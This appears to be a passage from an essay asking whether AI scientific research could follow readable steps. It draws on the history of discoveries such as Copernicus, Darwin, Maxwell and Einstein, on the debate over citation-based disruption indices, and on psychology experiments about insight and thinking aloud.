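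Copernicus's system had one clear advantage over Ptolemy's, which was that it explained why planets sometimes appear to stop and go backwards for a while. In his system this must happen whenever the Earth overtakes a planet or a faster planet overtakes the Earth, whereas Ptolemy had to add it separately. Copernicus's system also implied that Venus would show a full range of phases, like the Moon's, and Galileo saw these in 1610. But Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun, also implied both the backward motion and the phases.

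An automatic score based on the evidence of 1543 would therefore not have strongly favoured the better theory. Kepler's tables of 1627, which used elliptical orbits round the Sun, were far more accurate than any earlier ones. They came 84 years after Copernicus's book, much sooner than 1838 but still too late to be useful for training.

### Neptune, Vulcan and the weight of chlorine

Evidence against a theory can be as hard to interpret as evidence for it. In the nineteenth century, Uranus wasn't quite where Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet must be. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of that position, although the orbit he had calculated was considerably too large.

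Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory either. The orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, and it turns 43 arcseconds (43/3,600 of a degree) per century faster than the theory predicts. Le Verrier again suggested an unknown planet, later called Vulcan. Some observers claimed to have seen it, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915.

The reasoning was almost the same in both cases, but it was right in only one. Patel describes how someone loyal to Newton could have kept searching after the first search for Vulcan failed. Perhaps the planet was too small for existing telescopes, or dust was hiding it, or a magnetic field was disturbing the instruments. Any of these would have been a sensational discovery if true, so it was reasonable to look for them.

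Most anomalies have dull explanations. When the two Pioneer spacecraft slowed down slightly more than expected, some physicists wondered whether the theory of gravity was wrong. The spacecraft turned out to be giving off more heat in one direction than in others, which pushed them a little. A system rewarded for being right most of the time would learn to blame the instruments, and would miss the rare anomaly that shows a theory is wrong.

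In Patel's last example, better measurements made a partly correct idea look worse. William Prout suggested in 1815 that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Many elements came close, but chlorine weighed about 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impurities, but no chemical reaction could remove them. They then tried using fractions such as halves, but more careful measurements gave 35.46. About a century after Prout's proposal, scientists found that chlorine is a mixture of atoms that behave alike chemically but have different masses, called isotopes. Roughly three-quarters have a mass near 35 and a quarter near 37:

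(3/4 × 35) + (1/4 × 37) = 35.5

Anyone scoring Prout's idea against the best data of the 1860s would have rejected it. Patel concludes that developers can't easily train AI systems to make large conceptual breakthroughs, because nobody can recognise one until it has proved more productive than its rivals. Similarly, a commenter on his essay argued that such training needs a fixed objective, while scientists keep changing theirs.

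Patel picked cases with long delays, but some deep theories have passed a demanding test immediately. Astronomers had measured the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein, so he could test his theory as soon as he had the equations. Patel contrasts Newton, who could test gravity on the Moon's orbit, with Darwin, whose evidence built up gradually. Patel's cases show that a good theory can go without a useful score for a very long time, but not how often this happens.

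### A language model in 1633

In *Theory Is All You Need*, a related argument about where theories come from, Felin and Holweg (2024) imagine a language model trained on everything published by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. If asked whether the Earth goes round the Sun, it would answer no, because centuries of texts rejected the idea and only a few supported it. It might also produce text in favour of astrology, which Brahe had defended in print. Felin and Holweg think such a model cannot distinguish a correct but unpopular claim from a popular mistake, because its answers depend on how often claims appear in its training texts.

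Felin and Holweg argue that theory comes before data. In their view, people can hold a belief that goes beyond the available data, or even against it, and then act to produce new data. Their main example is the Wright brothers, who divided the problem of flight into lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew what to measure and which experiments to do. This is also a good example of dividing a problem at the frontier into parts people can understand, since the brothers could state each part before they had solved it.

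The argument about 1633 applies to a language model that only predicts text. Felin and Holweg doubted that such a model could produce new knowledge except through random flukes. But FunSearch had already shown that flukes can be enough. Its language model didn't have to identify the good ideas among those it generated, because an evaluator found the few that worked. Felin and Holweg also said they were describing AI as it was then and that future systems might be different.

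Their argument is harder to dismiss when the evaluator shares the model's weakness. In 1633, an evaluator that counted expert opinions would have favoured the Earth-centred system. One that used only observations would have had trouble choosing between Brahe's system and a Sun-centred one, at least until it included Kepler's improved orbits. A search can go beyond its training text only where someone can supply a check that doesn't just repeat that text.

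### Whether readable methods do any better

Ought proposed readable steps partly for questions whose answers come too late, including theoretical research, but checking each step might not identify the better theory. A careful supervisor checking Copernicus's reasoning in 1543 could have confirmed his geometry, as well as Ptolemy's. She would have had good reasons to object to the step where the Earth moves, since the physics of the time couldn't explain why nobody feels the motion. She might have rejected Copernicus's most important step while approving all of Ptolemy's.

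Patel also thinks scientists choose between theories using judgement and rules of thumb that nobody understands well enough to put into words. If so, people can't give a supervisor a reliable standard to apply. Even a good standard might not last, because research tends to get stuck where methods that worked before don't apply.

The objection therefore applies to readable methods too, but less strongly. The supervisor could see that backward motion follows from Copernicus's arrangement and that Ptolemy had to add it. She could also see that Copernicus's theory requires the stars to be extremely far away, and ask what would show whether they are. She could keep the theory as a promising minority view without accepting it. If an opaque system had only given Copernicus's theory a high score, she would have had no reason to trust the score and nothing to investigate.

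Supporters of opaque search can reply that most research doesn't involve replacing a basic theory. People need antibiotics, algorithms and mathematical constructions, and they can test all of these fairly soon. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve excels at finding results that are within reach of current mathematics but take a lot of effort, and that it probably isn't the right tool for problems that need deep new insights.

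Developers could also train models on historical cases. For example, they could give a model only what astronomers knew at a certain date, ask which ideas deserved more work, and score its answers by what happened later. But there have been few major changes of theory to train on, and people chose the examples knowing which theories succeeded. Similar arguments could also receive opposite scores, since astronomers predicted both Neptune and Vulcan from unexplained motion in a known planet's orbit, but only Neptune turned out to exist.

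Patel's answer is to support many rival research programmes at once. He expects that a society of AI scientists would need members with different biases, some of whom would defend an unpopular idea for decades, as Prout's followers did. This removes the need to choose a winner early, and computers could make it much easier to keep developing an idea on paper. The approach helps less when testing an idea requires a new telescope or particle accelerator, because someone then has to decide which scientist to fund before anyone can score the theories.

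## What the history of science shows about gradual and sudden discovery

Both sides of the dispute can find support in scientists' own stories. If great ideas arrive in a flash, nobody could have written down the steps that led to them, which supports the view that frontier research will stay opaque. But if ideas grow slowly out of ordinary work, people might be able to divide that work into steps they can understand. The stories aren't equally reliable, since some scientists recorded an idea on the day they had it and others described it to admirers decades later.

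| Scientist | Idea | Main record of how it arose | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré | A link between Fuchsian functions and geometry, 1880 | An essay of 1908 | About 28 years |
| Kekulé | The benzene ring, perhaps 1862 | A speech in 1890 | About 28 years |
| Darwin | Natural selection, 1838 | Dated notebooks | None |
| Maxwell | Light as an electromagnetic wave, 1861 | Letters and papers | Months |
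| Einstein | Special relativity, 1905 | Mostly recollections | 2 to 47 years |

### Insights remembered decades later

The best-known account of a sudden idea in mathematics is in Henri Poincaré's essay *L’Invention Mathématique*. He was working on functions he later called Fuchsian. Their values repeat, as the sine of an angle does when you add a full turn to the angle, but under more complicated transformations.

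Poincaré spent two weeks trying to prove that the functions he later called Fuchsian could not exist. One evening he drank black coffee and couldn't sleep, and by morning he had shown that some of them did exist. Later he left his home in Caen for a geological excursion. As he stepped onto a bus, he realized that the transformations he had been using were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry, in which parallel lines don't behave as they do on a flat page. He felt perfectly certain, carried on with a conversation, and checked the result when he got home.

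In 1880 Poincaré submitted three supplements to his prize essay, and historians published them in 1997. These documents help date his use of the geometry but can't confirm what happened on the step of the bus.

Even if every detail is right, the flash was only part of the work. Poincaré thought such inspirations came only after days of effort that seemed to have failed. Conscious work also had to follow, because the feeling of certainty was sometimes wrong. He suspected that the unconscious mind forms a great many combinations and uses a sense of beauty to select the promising ones. He described the rules for choosing as "felt rather than formulated", and so concluded that no machine could apply them. His argument, like Reichenbach's remark about a discovery machine, doesn't rule out a trained network.

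In January 1865, August Kekulé proposed that the six carbon atoms in benzene form a closed ring. At a celebration in Berlin 25 years later, he said that he had dozed by the fire, seen chains of atoms twisting like snakes, and watched one snake seize its own tail. In *It Began with a Daydream*, Rocke places the dream in early 1862, if it happened as Kekulé described.

At that time the evidence was against a ring. Chemists thought they had found two forms of benzene, and a related compound with only five carbon atoms. Research in 1863 and 1864 showed that these findings were mistaken. Chemists also began to suspect that replacing one of benzene's hydrogen atoms always gave the same compound, while replacing two could give three different ones. A symmetrical ring of six carbon atoms explains this, because all the positions are alike. It doesn't matter where the first replacement goes, and the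 second can go next to it, one place further round, or directly opposite.

Kekulé seems to have written down his benzene theory in the first half of 1864 and left it among his papers for nearly a year. Shortly before publishing it, he warned a friend that "the good parts are not new, and the new parts not good". According to Rocke, a chemist could draw more than 200 structures with benzene's formula, and the hard part was defending one of them with evidence. Even if the dream suggested a structure to Kekulé, he still needed evidence for it.

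Some scholars doubt that Kekulé had the dream at all, and one has called him a fraud. They point out that other chemists had drawn rings before 1865 and that Kekulé knew of their work. Rocke believes Kekulé was sincere, partly because nobody in 1890 was disputing his priority, so he had little reason to lie. But Rocke admits that a sincere man can still misremember something that happened 28 years earlier.

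### What Darwin and Maxwell wrote at the time

Charles Darwin wrote in his 1876 autobiography that when he happened to read Thomas Malthus on population in 1838, it at once struck him that favourable variations would tend to survive and unfavourable ones to die out. In *Darwin on Man* (1974), the psychologist Howard Gruber compared this recollection with the notebooks Darwin kept in 1838.

Darwin opened his first notebook on how species change in July 1837. He started with a theory that simple living things keep arising from lifeless matter, and that all the species descended from any one of them die out together after a fixed time. He soon gave up this theory but kept the picture of a branching tree of species, and he went on collecting facts about variation, inheritance and animal breeding.

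In his entry on Malthus, dated 28 September 1838, Darwin compared the pressure of population to a hundred thousand wedges forcing living things into gaps in nature. He didn't mark the entry as a triumph, and the next day he wrote at length about the sexual curiosity of primates. He didn't set out the theory as a few short principles until about two months later. Gruber concluded that the insight took shape over many months, and that Darwin had come across most of the ideas behind it before he recognised how they could work together.

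Other historians give the Malthus entry more weight than Gruber did, and someone can have a sudden idea without recording how it felt. But Darwin later remembered a process of well over a year mostly as a single moment. If Poincaré and Kekulé had kept notebooks like his, their discoveries might also look more gradual.

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked towards his theory of light through a series of imaginary machines. Nancy Nersessian, a philosopher who studies how scientists think, has reconstructed the process from Maxwell's papers and letters. He wanted to explain why magnetic lines of force seem to pull along their length and push apart sideways. He imagined space filled with tiny spinning cylinders of fluid, called vortices, because a spinning fluid bulges outwards and shortens along its axis.

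This created a new problem, because two neighbouring vortices that spin the same way rub against each other where they touch, as their surfaces move in opposite directions there. Engineers solve this in machinery by putting a small idle wheel between two larger ones, so Maxwell put a layer of small rolling particles between the vortices. He then found that a flow of these particles behaved like an electric current.

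To include static electricity, Maxwell made the vortices in his model elastic. An elastic material can carry waves, so in 1861 he used existing electrical measurements by two German physicists to calculate how fast waves would travel through the model's medium. He got about 311,000 kilometres per second. This was close to the best measurement of the speed of light at the time, about 315,000, so he concluded that light was a wave in the same medium. A few years later he derived his equations again without the vortices or the wheels.

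Each change addressed a specific problem in the previous model, so a reader can follow the whole sequence. But much of this record comes from papers Maxwell wrote to persuade other physicists. In 1902 Pierre Duhem accused him of falsifying an equation of elasticity to reach the speed of light, which he already knew. Maxwell had told a friend in 1861 that he worked out his equations before noticing how close their predicted speed was to that of light. His 1861 account is better evidence than a memory from old age, but it still depends on his word.

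Nobody starting in 1855 could have listed these steps. Maxwell added the idle wheels to prevent friction between vortices, a problem that arose only after he had invented the vortices.

### Einstein's seven years and five weeks

Holton (1966), in *Influences on Einstein's Early Work in Relativity Theory*, quotes a 1952 letter in which Albert Einstein said that five or six weeks passed between conceiving special relativity and finishing the paper. He added that this was hardly the theory's birth date, because he had been preparing the arguments and building blocks for years.

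*How Einstein Did Not Discover* (Norton, 2016) reconstructs those years. Physicists thought light travelled through a medium called the ether, and their theory of electricity and magnetism treated objects differently depending on whether they were moving through it. In that theory, a magnet moving past a wire creates an electric field that drives a current through the wire. If the wire moves past the magnet instead, there is no such field, yet the current is the same. Einstein became convinced that only relative motion mattered and tried for years to rewrite the theory accordingly.

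Einstein seems to have come close with the idea that light leaves its source at a fixed speed relative to the source, so that a moving lamp sends light forwards faster than a stationary one. But he couldn't make this fit the rest of electrodynamics. Norton thinks Einstein turned to the nature of time only in the final weeks, as a desperate last attempt. Einstein then found that he could keep the equations of electrodynamics unchanged if observers moving relative to each other disagreed about which events happen at the same time.

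A short calculation shows why they would disagree. Suppose someone sets two clocks, A and B, by sending a flash of light from A to B and back, assuming the trip takes equally long each way. A second observer sees both clocks moving at half the speed of light, in the direction from A to B. For her, light still travels at speed c. On the way out, B is moving away from the light, so the gap between them closes at only half of c. On the way back, A is moving toward the light, so the gap closes at one and a half times c. She therefore finds that the outward trip takes three times as long as the return, and concludes that the clocks don't agree.

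Einstein's memory of how he came to relativity may not be fully accurate. People often say he got there by asking childlike questions, especially what he would see if he chased a beam of light. He said he had thought of this at sixteen, in 1895 or 1896, but he first wrote about it in 1946, and that version mentions Maxwell's equations, which he didn't study until about 1898. The first known written report comes from Max Wertheimer, a psychologist who had questioned him for hours about his thinking, starting in 1916. Norton suspects that Wertheimer's questions helped to shape the memory.

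Few documents survive from before 1905, so Norton's version is partly inference too. In his account, the years of failure mattered because they showed Einstein that less drastic solutions didn't work. Someone who had the idea about time without doing that work would have had little reason to prefer it to other strange ideas.

### Revolutions seen from close up

The historian Thomas Kuhn gave the most influential account of sudden change in science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles with a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions, called a paradigm, that they don't question. If enough results seriously conflict with the paradigm, the field enters a crisis, and scientists may eventually replace the paradigm with another. The new paradigm changes what counts as a good question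 and a good answer, so Kuhn thought that supporters of the old and new paradigms could never settle their disagreement by logic and experiment alone. He compared the change to suddenly seeing a drawing of a duck as a rabbit.

Kuhn wrote that a new paradigm sometimes emerges all at once, in the middle of the night, in the mind of someone deeply immersed in a crisis. He called that final stage inscrutable, which is close to the view that frontier reasoning can't be specified. He also thought that scientists learn normal science, the routine research done within a paradigm, mainly by working through examples, and that they often can't state the rules they follow. He cited Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge in support. If he was right, even normal science, which sounds much easier to divide into steps, may be hard for a designer to write down in full.

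The philosopher Stephen Toulmin objected that Kuhn's revolutions look sudden only from a distance. He compared Kuhn to early geologists who explained the landscape by a few great catastrophes, until others showed that many small changes could produce it. The change from Copernicus to Newton took almost 150 years, and many astronomers during that time combined old and new ideas.

Some of Kuhn's own research supports this objection. He pointed out that nobody can say exactly when oxygen was discovered. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 but mistook it for another gas. The next year he decided it was ordinary air with its phlogiston removed. Antoine Lavoisier came closer to the modern view over the following years, but he was still wrong about oxygen's role in acids and heat. In 1978 Kuhn also argued that Max Planck, who usually gets the credit for starting quantum theory in 1900, had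 not meant that energy really comes in separate packets. On this account, other physicists made the break with older physics several years later.

A change can therefore replace fundamental ideas and still take decades. This is consistent with Kuhn's theory, since he never said that everyone in a field changes their mind overnight. But it makes a large change in ideas weaker evidence of a mysterious leap in one person's head.

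### Discoveries that several people made

Alfred Russel Wallace thought of natural selection in February 1858, while ill with fever in the Malay Archipelago. By his own later account, he remembered Malthus, saw within a couple of hours how the theory worked, and wrote it out over the next few evenings. He sent it to Darwin, who had been working on the same theory for almost 20 years without publishing it. Wallace reached the idea much more suddenly than Darwin, but he had wanted to explain the origin of species since the 1840s and had published a paper in 1855 on where new species appear.

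As *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* points out, natural selection seems simple enough for a herder to have thought of it thousands of years earlier. Thomas Huxley said he had been extremely stupid not to think of it. Patel suggests people first needed other findings, such as fossils of extinct species, reports from long voyages, and Charles Lyell's evidence that the Earth was extremely old. Darwin and Wallace both credited Lyell.

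In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They asked whether such advances were inevitable once a culture had the necessary elements. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later examined 264 cases. Merton argued that such multiple discoveries are the normal pattern, and that many discoveries are credited to one person because other researchers stopped their own work when they saw the result published.

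Chance offers another explanation. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested imagining 1,000 possible discoveries, each with an average of one discoverer, and letting luck decide who finds what. The expected number that exactly k people will find is then

1,000 × e⁻¹ / k!

where k! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to k.

| Independent discoverers | Expected by chance | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
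| 0 | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed this into a theory of creativity and found a similar pattern in 579 cases. He thinks that a culture supplies the ingredients for discoveries, but that each scientist's attempts to combine them have only a small chance of success. He argues that if discoveries were inevitable, most would have many discoverers, but pairs are by far the most common kind of multiple discovery. In Price's version, more than a third of possible discoveries remain unmade for the time being.

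The fit is less impressive than it looks because Price chose the number 1,000 to match Merton's total, the formula predicts far too few cases with six or more discoverers, and nobody can count the discoveries that people missed. Findings that such lists count as the same discovery may also have been different. Kuhn found a dozen people who had each grasped part of the conservation of energy between 1830 and 1850, and he said that no two of them had started out saying the same thing.

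Both readings count against the idea that a discovery needs one irreplaceable mind. On Simonton's reading, as in FunSearch, discovery takes many attempts, most of which fail. Neither reading implies that anyone could have written down the successful attempt as a procedure. Darwin and Wallace both needed Malthus to arrive at natural selection, but many other naturalists had read him without arriving at it.

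### What citations can and can't measure

Case studies cover only a few famous scientists, so some researchers look for patterns in millions of papers. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Brian Uzzi and colleagues, 2013) analysed 17.9 million papers. It compared how often each pair of journals was cited together in a paper with how often the pair would occur if the citations were shuffled at random. A paper counted as conventional if its typical pair was common, and as novel if its most unusual pairs were rare.

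They then looked at which papers were among the 5 percent most cited. Of the papers that were both conventional and novel, 9.1 percent were in this group, compared with 5.8 percent of those that were only conventional, 5.3 percent of those that were only novel, and 2.1 percent of those that were neither. Highly cited papers therefore tended to add a few unusual combinations to a mostly familiar base. This fits Darwin, who added an idea about human population to years of work on animals and plants. But citations measure influence, and the study can't show how scientists came to make these combinations.

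A 2023 *Nature* paper by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk drew more attention. It analyzed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents using a measure called the CD index. For each paper, the index compares three counts of later papers: F cite the paper but none of its references, B cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

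CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 12, the score is 4/20, or 0.2. Park and colleagues call a paper disruptive if its score is near 1, which means that later authors cite it but not the earlier work it cites. A score near −1 means that they cite it together with that earlier work. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score for papers fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field. In the physical sciences it fell from 0.36 to 0.

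Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the decline to missing data. If a database has lost the references of the paper in the example, B and R become 0, all eight papers that cite it count towards F, and its score rises from 0.2 to 1. Because of a bug in the plotting software, the published charts omitted 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1, although the averages still included them. These were only about 4 percent of the papers, but the decline almost disappeared when Holst and colleagues removed them. They also checked 100 papers that a similar database listed without references and found that 93 had some. If older records are more likely to have lost their references, the average will fall as the records improve, even if science hasn't changed.

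Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics had used a poor database. It listed editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides as research. Park and colleagues' own database included 48 of the 100 papers, with correct references for 45. When they ran the critics' statistical model on their original data, the score still fell by 0.082. They compare this to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, which they put at 0.091. The raw averages fell much more, but the model also adjusts for other changes in how scientists cite.

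*Nature* published the criticism and the reply together on 12 August 2026. VUB, the Belgian university where Holst works, says that almost the whole decline disappears after correction, but doesn't claim that science has become more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says that the remaining decline is large. The title of the critics' comment is milder than in their 2024 version, and says only that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. That leaves room for a real decline much smaller than the original headlines suggested.

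Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that changes in the number of citations also distort the index. Scientists now cite more papers than they used to, so more later papers will share at least one reference with any given paper. If R in the example grew from 12 to 32, the score would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 with no change in how anyone used the paper. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), an earlier version of the same study, reports that Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, found that many citations were missing from patent records too, and that after correcting for this, disruption had increased in several areas of technology.

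*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline in disruptiveness. Park, Leahey and Funk are among the authors, and many of the studies use the same kind of citation data, so the studies are not all independent evidence. Some don't use citations, including one that analysed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Exceptions to the decline include fetal surgery and AI research after 2014. Another of the listed studies, which covered 41 million papers, found that the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same.

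Whether unusual combinations are becoming rarer also depends on the baseline. Park and colleagues found that they were. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) found the opposite when it compared every period with the same historical pattern, instead of recalculating what counted as unusual for each period.

Researchers still use the index. Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* describes a 2026 study of 12.5 million scientists, which found that they become less likely to produce disruptive work as they age. The study links this partly to the end of compulsory retirement for American academics in 1994. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the study's use of the index. Curry and Waltman (2026) argue in *Disruption eruption* that the dispute shows why such research needs to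 be more open. The database's licence prevented Park's team from publishing its paper-by-paper data, which made it harder for critics to repeat the analysis exactly.

The index has a more basic limitation for the dispute about readable steps. It measures how later papers cite a paper, not the reasoning that produced it. An idea from a dream would get the same score as one from ten years of careful notes if both were cited in the same way.

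### Gradual work without a plan

Whether a discovery was gradual or sudden does not show whether anyone could have specified its steps beforehand. Darwin's notebooks record small steps that a reader can follow, yet nobody could have given him a list of those steps in 1837. Whoever wrote it would have had to know which of Darwin's theories would fail, and that a book on human population would matter.

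A sudden step can also be easy to explain. One sentence is enough to explain the idea Poincaré had on the bus to anyone who knows the mathematics, and students learn Einstein's argument about clocks in an afternoon. Scientists can explain exactly what an idea is and why it works even if they can't say where it came from.

Sometimes a new idea makes the work that follows easier to specify. In April 1865 Kekulé told a friend that young chemists in need of dissertation topics would find plenty in his theory that benzene's carbon atoms form a ring. From the ring, they could work out which compounds to make and how many forms of each to expect. A supervisor could have written out those tasks and checked the answers, but only after someone had proposed the ring.

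The cases therefore give some support to Ought's hope that people can follow research as it develops, and much less to the hope that designers can lay out its stages in advance. They also don't show that training a system by scoring millions of its attempts would work instead. Darwin and Maxwell learned from failure, but they tried only a handful of theories over several years and usually knew what was wrong with each.

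Historical accounts also leave out most of the failures. Poincaré admits that false ideas had come to him with the same feeling of certainty, but he describes only ones that worked. If a mathematician had 100 flashes of insight and 5 were right, her memoirs would probably include only the 5, and a reader would think insight far more reliable than it was. The same selection makes slow methods look more reliable too. Many people must have filled notebooks as patiently as Darwin did without finding anything, and few historians read those notebooks.

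Even with a good record, hindsight can make the path to a discovery look clearer than it was at the time. Gruber knew that Darwin would reach natural selection, so he could recognise its ingredients in earlier entries. In 1837 those ingredients were mixed with dozens of other ideas that looked just as promising.

Another kind of selection matters more for opaque machines. Scientists usually have to explain an idea before others accept it, so the discoveries in history books are mostly ones that somebody managed to explain. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is a partial exception. He filled his notebooks with more than 3,000 results and almost no proofs. Other mathematicians spent much of the twentieth century proving them, and found that very few were wrong. They could work through the results one by one because there were only a few thousand, and a proof could settle each one.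 A machine could produce such results much faster, and no historical precedent shows how many of them people would come to understand.

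## What psychology experiments show about insight

Historians work from what scientists wrote down or remembered, but psychologists can give people a problem and question them while they solve it. They have often studied insight this way. In insight, a solution arrives suddenly and the solver can't report the steps that led to it. Psychologists disagree about whether insight comes from a separate kind of thinking or from ordinary thinking whose steps the solver doesn't notice.

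### A prisoner and a rope

A prisoner in a tower has a rope half as long as he needs to reach the ground. He divides it in half, ties the two parts together and escapes. How does he do it?

The prisoner untwists the rope into two thinner ropes, each as long as the original, and ties them end to end. Cutting across the rope is the obvious way to divide it, but tying those pieces together would make it no longer than before. Psychologists call this an insight problem because the solver has to give up a natural way of seeing it. In a more ordinary problem, someone has to measure out 77 ounces of water with containers that hold 163, 25, 14 and 11 ounces. She can fill the largest, then pour out 25 ounces three times and 11 ounces once, and she can see herself getting closer as the amount left falls to 138, 113, 88 and finally 77.

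Some psychologists think insight depends on a special process outside awareness. Stellan Ohlsson, for example, suggests that misunderstanding the problem keeps the solver from recalling what she needs, such as the fact that ropes are made of strands. That memory may still gradually become more active without her noticing. When it is active enough to enter her awareness, the answer seems to come from nowhere.

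Robert Weisberg thinks insight is ordinary thinking, a view close to Simon's account of discovery. He and Jessica Fleck studied a problem in which people have to attach a candle to a wall, using matches and a box of tacks. Some first try to tack the candle to the wall. When this fails, they may notice how heavy the candle is, look for a sturdier support, and think of emptying the box and tacking it to the wall as a shelf. Each idea is a sensible response to the previous failure.

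Solvers sometimes use information without knowing it. In an experiment that Norman Maier reported in 1931, people had to tie together two hanging strings that were too far apart to hold at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one string and swing it. Maier hinted at this by setting a string moving as if by accident. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) note that people soon found the solution but claimed not to have noticed the hint. They also cite three experiments in which clues that people weren't aware of seeing improved their performance on insight problems, in some cases fivefold.

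Ordinary thinking includes steps that people can't report. For example, nobody can describe how they recall a friend's name, only that it came to them. So a step that people can't report doesn't have to come from a special process.

Experiments with distraction don't settle the matter either. Hans Stuyck and colleagues gave people word puzzles and asked some to remember flashing numbers at the same time. According to Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), people solved an average of 17 to 19 puzzles by insight, however much they had to remember. This suggests that insight needs little conscious effort. But other psychologists have found that people with better working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) solve more such puzzles by insight.

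### Whether solvers feel the answer coming

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked people to mark every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution, on a line from "cold" to "hot". In the first experiment, 19 people gave usable ratings on insight problems, including the rope problem, and on step-by-step problems, including the water-container problem. In the second, 39 people gave usable ratings on insight problems and school algebra. During the last minute before a correct answer, ratings rose gradually for algebra but changed little for insight problems until the answer came.

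The contrast was weaker than this description may suggest. For each person, Metcalfe and Wiebe compared how steeply the ratings rose on the problems she solved, using the formula

γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of problem pairs in which the ratings rose more steeply for the step-by-step problem, and D is the number in which they rose more steeply for the insight problem. The average γ was 0.26 in the first experiment, which means that the step-by-step problem had the steeper rise in 63 percent of pairs, and 0.35 in the second, which means about 68 percent. If the kind of problem had made no difference, the figure would be 50 percent.

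People in the second experiment also predicted which problems they would solve. Their predictions were moderately accurate for algebra but hardly better than chance for insight problems. They expected to solve 59 percent of the insight problems but solved 34 percent.

These results show that insight often surprises people, but surprise doesn't require an unconscious process. Someone trying a lock's combinations one by one can report every step and still not know how close she is to opening it. Metcalfe and Wiebe left open whether the underlying processes differ, and proposed using the sudden jump in the ratings to define insight.

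Later evidence complicates that proposal. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016), which Metcalfe co-wrote, 51 people watched 32 short videos of magic tricks and tried to work out how the magician did them. This time the participants themselves said whether they had solved each one by insight. Their feelings of closeness to a solution followed the same pattern whether or not they reported insight.

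Metcalfe had found earlier that when people working on insight problems felt they were getting steadily closer to a solution, they tended to give a wrong answer. If the same is true of research, a supervisor who rewards visible progress at every step may encourage people to stay on the wrong track.

### Whether thinking aloud has a cost

Readable reasoning has to be put into words or symbols. If that makes some solutions harder to find, a process-based system could miss discoveries even if every step it produced was sound.

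In *Thoughts Beyond Words* (1993), Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks interrupted students two minutes into each insight problem. For the next minute and a half, some students wrote down how they had been trying to solve it and others did a crossword. The writers then solved 36 percent of the problems and the crossword group 46 percent. When the experimenters repeated the test, the figures were 37 and 48 percent, and students who worked without interruption solved 51 percent. The crossword group did no better than the uninterrupted students, so the difference was probably due to the writing doing harm.

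Schooler and colleagues then asked students to think aloud as they worked. In the last experiment, which had 80 usable participants, thinking aloud reduced success on insight problems by 35 percentage points and on step-by-step problems by less than 2. When other students were first told that some of the problems might need a fresh approach, thinking aloud reduced success on both kinds, by 22 and 29 points. The researchers suspected that the hint led students to search their memories for an unusual approach even when they didn't need one, and that talking interfered with this search.

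They think words draw attention to whatever is easy to describe. In an earlier study, people who wrote down their reasons before rating strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than people who only tasted and rated them. Simon and the psychologist Anders Ericsson had argued that people can usually report their thoughts as they occur without changing those thoughts, though doing so may slow their thinking. But the students who thought aloud took no longer on the problems they did solve.

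Several later experiments did not find the effect. Fleck and Weisberg gave the candle problem to 34 people who thought aloud and 18 who worked silently, and found no difference in success. Weisberg also found none on three other insight problems, with 55 people in each group. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010), in *Verbalization and problem solving*, noted that at least two of the three insight problems in the key experiments by Schooler and colleagues were spatial, like the rope problem, while the step-by-step problems were mainly verbal. They suggested this could explain the conflicting results, because describing a shape in words may be hard whether or not the problem needs insight.

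To separate the two, Gilhooly and his co-authors gave 80 students 32 problems, with four minutes for each. Half the students thought aloud and half worked in silence. The table shows the percentage of problems they solved. It leaves out problems that nearly all or almost none of the silent students solved.

| Type of problem | Silent | Thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal, insight | 65 | 64 |
| Spatial, insight | 49 | 42 |
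| Verbal, step-by-step | 54 | 61 |
| Spatial, step-by-step | 41 | 35 |

Thinking aloud slightly reduced success on spatial problems, both insight and step-by-step. It made almost no difference on verbal insight problems and may have helped on verbal step-by-step problems.

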